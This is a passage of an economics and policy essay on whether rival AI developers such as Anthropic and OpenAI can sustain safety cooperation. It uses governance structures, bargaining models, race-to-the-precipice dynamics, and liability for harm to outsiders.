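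The law doesn't make these missions very binding. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public-benefit form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance their duties, so a rival or an accident victim can't.

Anthropic created the Trust to deal with this. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect a majority of the board. But the founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

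Companies can also rewrite their promises. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter aimed at the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. That change is mild, but between April and July 2026 Anthropic issued three new versions of its main safety policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework. Frequent revision may only mean that the company is learning, but a partner couldn't count on the wording staying the same.

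In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

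If OpenAI kept this promise, it would ease the last-round problem, because OpenAI would share more just when a rival was about to win. But the charter doesn't name a partner or set terms, and OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and is close enough. OpenAI isn't publicly known to have invoked the promise, and a rival would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to hand over a checkpoint.

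### When one company's accident hurts them all

A serious accident at one developer could hurt the others, either directly or because customers and governments stopped trusting the whole industry. Each developer would then have a selfish reason to make its rivals' models safer.

Suppose that in each period there is a 10% chance of an accident at one of the two developers, and that an accident would cost each of them 20, whoever caused it. If they share safety work, the chance falls to 5%. Without a deal they expect to earn 8 and 2, and with one they expect to earn a combined 18. The surplus from a deal grows from 6 to 8, and Nash's rule gives them 12 and 6.

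A cheat withholds some of the safety work, so suppose the chance of an accident in that period stays at 10%. Defecting is then worth 14 to the first firm and 12 to the second. The discount factors they need are

(14 − 12) / (14 − 8) = 0.33 and (12 − 6) / (12 − 2) = 0.6

compared with 0.5 and 0.7 when neither firm had to worry about accidents. These figures are invented, but the direction makes sense, because a firm that weakens its partner's safety work also puts itself in danger.

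American nuclear power companies reacted this way after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced people from other companies to inspect each plant and shares lessons from mistakes. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more accident could have ended the whole industry. But most of these companies sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost few customers by helping one another.

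AI developers probably share less of the damage than this. California sued only OpenAI over the July hack. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singled the company out over a problem that has "been identified by every major AI lab". An accident at OpenAI might even help Anthropic, if customers switched over in response. The shared danger gives developers a strong reason to cooperate on the worst accidents, but a weaker one on failures that embarrass only one of them.

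### The chance of a decisive lead

A developer has less reason to share if it thinks its next model could speed up its own research so much that nobody would catch up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

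Suppose defecting gave either firm a 5% chance of a lead worth 100. This would add 5 to each firm's expected payoff from defecting, and the firms would need discount factors of 0.73 and 0.8 under the Nash split. If the firms expected such a lead, the last-round problem would also return.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) showed in *Racing to the Precipice* how such a race can undermine safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity.

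If everyone knows that one of two teams leads by a gap g, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − g, where s is the leader's level. That is worth about s − g to the follower, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind only if

s − g ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ g/e

So the leader can't choose a safety level above g/e, the gap divided by enmity, without being overtaken. With a gap of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, its safety level can be at most 0.2, and the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If enmity is 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

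The danger is therefore greatest when the teams are close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be. But the formula also suggests a good reason to share revenue. A developer that received part of its rival's income would mind losing the race less, which would lower the enmity, e. A fixed fee, which is less likely to raise antitrust problems, wouldn't have this effect, because a developer would receive the same amount whoever won. Sharing revenue may not reduce enmity much, though, if the developers care more about power or prestige than money, or if they think a rival's success would be bad for the world.

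Disclosure may make the race more dangerous. In the same model, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a follower that knows the gap is small can see that a little more risk would let it overtake. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that a team cuts back on safety when it learns that a rival is close, but feels less pressure to do so when it learns that the rival is far behind.

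A company that reports how fast its research is accelerating could make a close race worse. Reports on how to test or secure a model seem much less likely to do so. SB 53 mostly requires the safer kind, though describing what a model might help someone do almost inevitably reveals something about the model's capabilities.

These models simplify a lot. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety only slows a team down, whereas real customers will pay for some kinds of safety. The race also has a single winner, which fits a case where one team gains a decisive lead better than an industry where the best AI system changes every few months. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, found that the outcome depends heavily on how soon a team can win, and that teams that ignore safety tend to win short races. They also found conditions in which forcing teams to be careful would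 leave society worse off, because it would delay the benefits by more than the risk justified.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Splitting the gains better between the two developers wouldn't protect people outside the deal. Suppose the developers can choose between two joint projects. A quick one earns them 20 in total and, compared with no deal, causes other people an expected harm of 10. A careful one earns them 19 and causes an expected harm of 2. Under Nash's rule with side payments, they would choose the quick project and receive 13 and 7, rather than the 12.5 and 6.5 they would receive from the careful one. That choice earns the developers 1 more in total but increases the expected harm to other people by 8.

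The rule leaves out these people's losses, as it does those of smaller competitors, so it would give the same answer if the harm were 1,000. Changing the percentages doesn't help, because with any given percentages both developers get more from splitting 20 than from splitting 19. A public-benefit company is supposed to consider outsiders, but its duty to balance their interests doesn't specify how much weight to give their losses.

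If the developers had to pay for the harm, the quick project would be worth 10 to them, less than the 14 they earn apart, so they would reject it. They would choose the careful project instead, which would be worth 17, and split the surplus of 3.

This works only if the developers can pay. Suppose they own 100 between them and face a 1% chance of causing 1,000 in damage. The expected harm is 10, but they expect to pay only 1, because they would go bankrupt after paying 100. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Insurance usually helps, since an insurer can pay more than the company and will charge more for reckless behavior.

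Anthropic has warned investors in a filing that the whole insurance industry may not have "sufficient capacity" to cover the worst AI accidents at even one company, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If the developers can't pay for an accident and nobody will insure them against it, the law has to prevent it in advance, for example by requiring safety tests before a model's release.
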